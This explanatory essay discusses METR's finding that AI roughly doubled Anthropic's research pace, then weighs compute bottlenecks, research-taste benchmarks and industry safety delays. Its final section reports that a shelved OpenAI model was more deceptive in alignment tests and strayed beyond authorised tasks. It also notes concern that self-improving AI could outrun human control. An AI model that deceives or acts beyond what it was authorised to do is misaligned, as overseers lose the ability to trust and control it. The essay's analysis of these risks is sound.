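The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. The range in the second row comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is spread, most of which fit the data about equally well. The evaluators suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, to explain the 1.4. Most but not all of the team settled on a doubling.

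A doubled pace means Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, where a program or another model can grade the answer. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the evaluators warned progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much.

METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, so faster compute growth did not explain the speed-up. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's researchers did not agree on a figure, and one told the evaluators that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

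Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own, but accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before the evaluators had reached any conclusion.

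The most important missing evidence about where the work lies concerns bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators found none that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the published version omits the details of the bottlenecks they considered and their estimates of algorithmic progress. Those data would show how fast the problems are getting harder.

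Anthropic's own figures had also changed quickly. In its public August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and one of its indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

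The result surprised many people, though Mowshowitz thought it should not have. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has worked on such forecasts, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for a new model.

### A lasting change or a single jump

A trend can look steeper because progress has sped up, or because one unusually good model arrived partway through. A single jump is much weaker evidence of a growing feedback loop, since it may not happen again.

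dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, a discussion thread. On the original graph, the recent trend is about 29 points a year. A jump with Mythos, a new and larger family of Anthropic models, fits the data well when combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. As an illustration, suppose the old rate was 15 points a year. A rise to 24.5 points a year plus a single jump of 4.5 points gives 29 points in the first year, the same as a near doubling. In the second year it gives only 24.5. The scores of newer unreleased models made a jump with no change of slope unlikely, so this version is a smaller acceleration and not a denial of one.

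A more serious objection is about what caused the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that the leading edge of the public index had already doubled its pace once, in mid to late 2024. Developers had then begun training models to reason at length through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. That doubling came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled once, about a year later, in late 2025.

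Nobody attributes OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist questions whether Anthropic's doubling needs a different explanation, since it could come from the same training method, adopted later. This would also help explain why the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers, whose earlier progress was faster.

The objection fits the evaluators' view that other causes mattered in late 2025. They think AI has since become the main cause, but their reasons are redacted. A new training method would lift progress to a higher and roughly constant pace, as it seems to have done at OpenAI, while growing help from AI should make the pace keep rising. A year of data is too little to tell the two explanations apart.

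### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

If AI did double the pace, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. The calculation has four steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each normally adds one unit a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still adds one, algorithms have to add three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms normally add two units for every one from compute, they must go from two to five, or 2.5 times as fast.
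2. Cotra widens this to between two and three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.
3. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, research speeds up by the square root of the increase. Going two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
4. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas faster. After several months, keeping up the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did, so Cotra raises the figure to about ten.

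Cotra compares the result to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. This is worth more than having nine more colleagues, because people lose time coordinating. Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research as much by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies the first and third steps to the assessment's range of speed-ups, assuming that algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally. The last column shows the case where only 80% of the speed-up came from AI. It makes no allowance for ideas getting harder.

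| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour needed | Labour needed from AI's 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 times | 6 times |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 times | 16 times |

Small differences in the measured pace imply very large differences in labour. If the 1.9 figure is right, "about ten" is a reasonable central guess, but the published evidence fits anything from a slight gain to a more than twentyfold one.

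Cotra found it encouraging that Anthropic's staff reported a roughly twelvefold productivity gain from the best internal model. That figure came from informal emoji polls on Slack. METR treated it as very loose evidence, and the developer trial is a good reason to do so. Staff productivity is also just one input to the company's progress, which METR thought had only doubled.

If the tenfold figure is right, the staff now do the equivalent of five years of their former work in six months, and in that time make the progress that used to take a year. Each unit of progress therefore takes about five times as much labour as before, in half the time. This estimate fits both the expectation of the 1990s critics that a great deal of work would remain and the expectation of their opponents that it would go quickly.

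But most of the fivefold increase in Cotra's arithmetic comes from inputs that AI didn't speed up, so it doesn't measure *h*, the difficulty factor. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, and researchers who can do ten times the work have far less than ten times the computing power. Only the last step, which turns a range of four to nine into ten, allows for harder ideas, and Cotra chose it by judgement.

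### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Cotra's "naive extrapolation" is that better AI will keep raising researchers' output, which will produce better AI, and that this could lead to superintelligence within a year. By the same arithmetic, doubling the pace again, to four times the old rate, would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast as they used to. That would take 49 times the original labour, more than five times as much as the first doubling required. The loop can accelerate that much only if AI's contribution to research grows even faster.

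Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop sustains itself if each point on the index raises research effort by about 15%, and from an earlier survey they put the actual figure at 9%. If the staff's twelvefold figure is accurate and AI gave them no help before October 2025, the increase over the following year's 29 points also averages about 9% per point. Any earlier help would lower that average. The larger number in the polls is therefore no evidence that the loop is stronger than it was in the earlier survey, because the models had also gained many more points. The comparison assumes that Anthropic's index has roughly the same scale as the public one, and an average can hide a recent increase in the effect per point.

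Davidson, who had modelled this kind of acceleration in 2023, drew two separate conclusions. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), the result is strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research and only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson divides the loop into three stages:

- A more capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to, since a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour.
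- More labour adds to total research effort, even with the same computers. A doubled pace rules out the strictest views about compute bottlenecks, on which extra labour would have made hardly any difference. A bottleneck could still appear later.
- More research effort produces a more capable AI. This stage looks slightly stronger than before, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier.

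The third point is a good answer to people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up. If AI didn't cause it, something else made progress easier, which also helps the loop. The argument is weaker if the cause was a single new training method, since its gains may run out.

Davidson's argument against strict bottlenecks assumes that labour produced the doubling. If Anthropic was mainly catching up with OpenAI's training methods, the doubling is weak evidence about whether ten times the labour can make up for a shortage of computers. Cotra's square root has the same weakness. If labour counted for only a third of research effort and computing for the rest, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take almost 16 times the labour rather than six, and under the strictest assumptions about bottlenecks no amount of labour would be enough.

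### Faster work on the same computers

In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) objects to extrapolating from Cotra's figures because compute is a bottleneck. Experiments also need electricity and clean data, and faster labour puts more pressure on checking results.

Evidence from inside the laboratories is mixed. One Anthropic researcher told METR's evaluators that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. In that case labour had been the bottleneck and AI relieved it. OpenAI published data on its own research in November, and Grendel1209 (2026) reviewed the graphs in *Grendel1209's Shortform*. Researchers' use of coding tools had grown about tenfold since July, and lines of code per contributor had grown about eightfold on a naive reading, but the number of experiments per researcher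 had almost levelled out.

Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against a doubled pace at Anthropic, because OpenAI's models are nearly as good and should have brought similar gains. That conclusion is premature, since one company can use similar tools better than another, and experiments can get better or larger while their number stays constant. But if researchers already use all the computers they have, a constant number is what we would expect from O'Shei's objection. Faster coding might still let them choose and prepare each experiment more carefully.

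Researchers have tended to expect engineering to be automated first. The eight whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 thought automation would come early to coding and debugging. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, made a similar point in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), after a week of conversations in San Francisco. He thinks the industry's top researchers expect AI to overtake them because they see how fast it is improving at infrastructure and engineering. He agrees that models will be superhuman at running large clusters of chips within a few years. He argues that this will make it much easier to experiment but won't make the models dramatically different in nature. He also expects good ideas to become more valuable as they become easier to execute well.

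Lambert had named the sceptical case in March, in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026). He argues that self-improvement is real, with coding assistants already making formidable technical problems approachable, but that it does not lead to a fast takeoff. He still expected a year or more of rapid progress. Like Chollet before him, he disputes how far a gain in one part of research carries over to the whole. His argument's weak point is the testable assumption that AI will stay much worse at ideas than at engineering.

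### Telling good research from bad

People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November. The *Technical primer* describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. METR similarly found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

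TASTE, a test that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, measures this kind of judgement directly. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. In November Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, scored below it.

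With only 92 pairs, even the 60% score is weak evidence of any judgement. It means about 55 correct answers, and random guessing would get at least that many about 4% of the time. Testing several models and reporting the best makes a lucky score more likely. The safest reading is that models showed little or no skill, and that several months of rapid progress elsewhere brought no visible improvement. The test is also a limited measure of research judgement in general, because it covers one field and the correct answer is the project experts preferred, not the one that turned out better.

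AI does far better when it can measure its own success. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported on AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic, trying to make models behave as intended. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

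The two results are consistent. An agent with a reliable score can try a hundred methods and keep the best, so it needs little judgement about which will work. Choosing between two proposals takes more judgement, because nobody has run either one and nothing corrects a bad choice until much later. People also chose the ten failures and how to measure them, much as they wrote the tests for AIDE² and similar systems. So AI now does much of the search for solutions, but people still mostly decide which problems are worth solving.

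That division may not last, and it will get harder to tell when it ends. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from tests of public models that the abilities useful in AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic has the same problem with its benchmarks, because its models score close to the maximum on more and more of them.

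### Work on safety

Some of the remaining work does not make AI more capable. In 2002, Yudkowsky divided up the effort of building a seed AI and set aside 10% for making it reliably benevolent. In autumn 2026, unfinished work of this kind delayed leading models at two companies.

OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the problems kept one model from release and delayed OpenAI by some weeks. The company said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

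On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In September he had called for the whole industry to slow down and warned that AI's growing ability to build its successors, "left unchecked", could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.

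Amodei also announced an experiment on the loop itself, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. If a new model arrives every six months, the wait adds at most about 8% to the cycle. If one arrives every month, it adds nearly half. A fixed safety delay would therefore matter most during the fast acceleration that people worry about, provided the company kept to it when it slowed research the most.

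The six-week delay will probably have a small effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime.

AISI points out that faster AI research could outpace efforts to measure what models can do, assess the risks and develop safeguards. It also notes that as AI systems do more of the work, each generation has more influence on the next. If people still have to find and fix the most important flaws, that work could limit how fast a careful company moves long after AI can do the rest, while a careless company would skip it and could build its next model without the delay.
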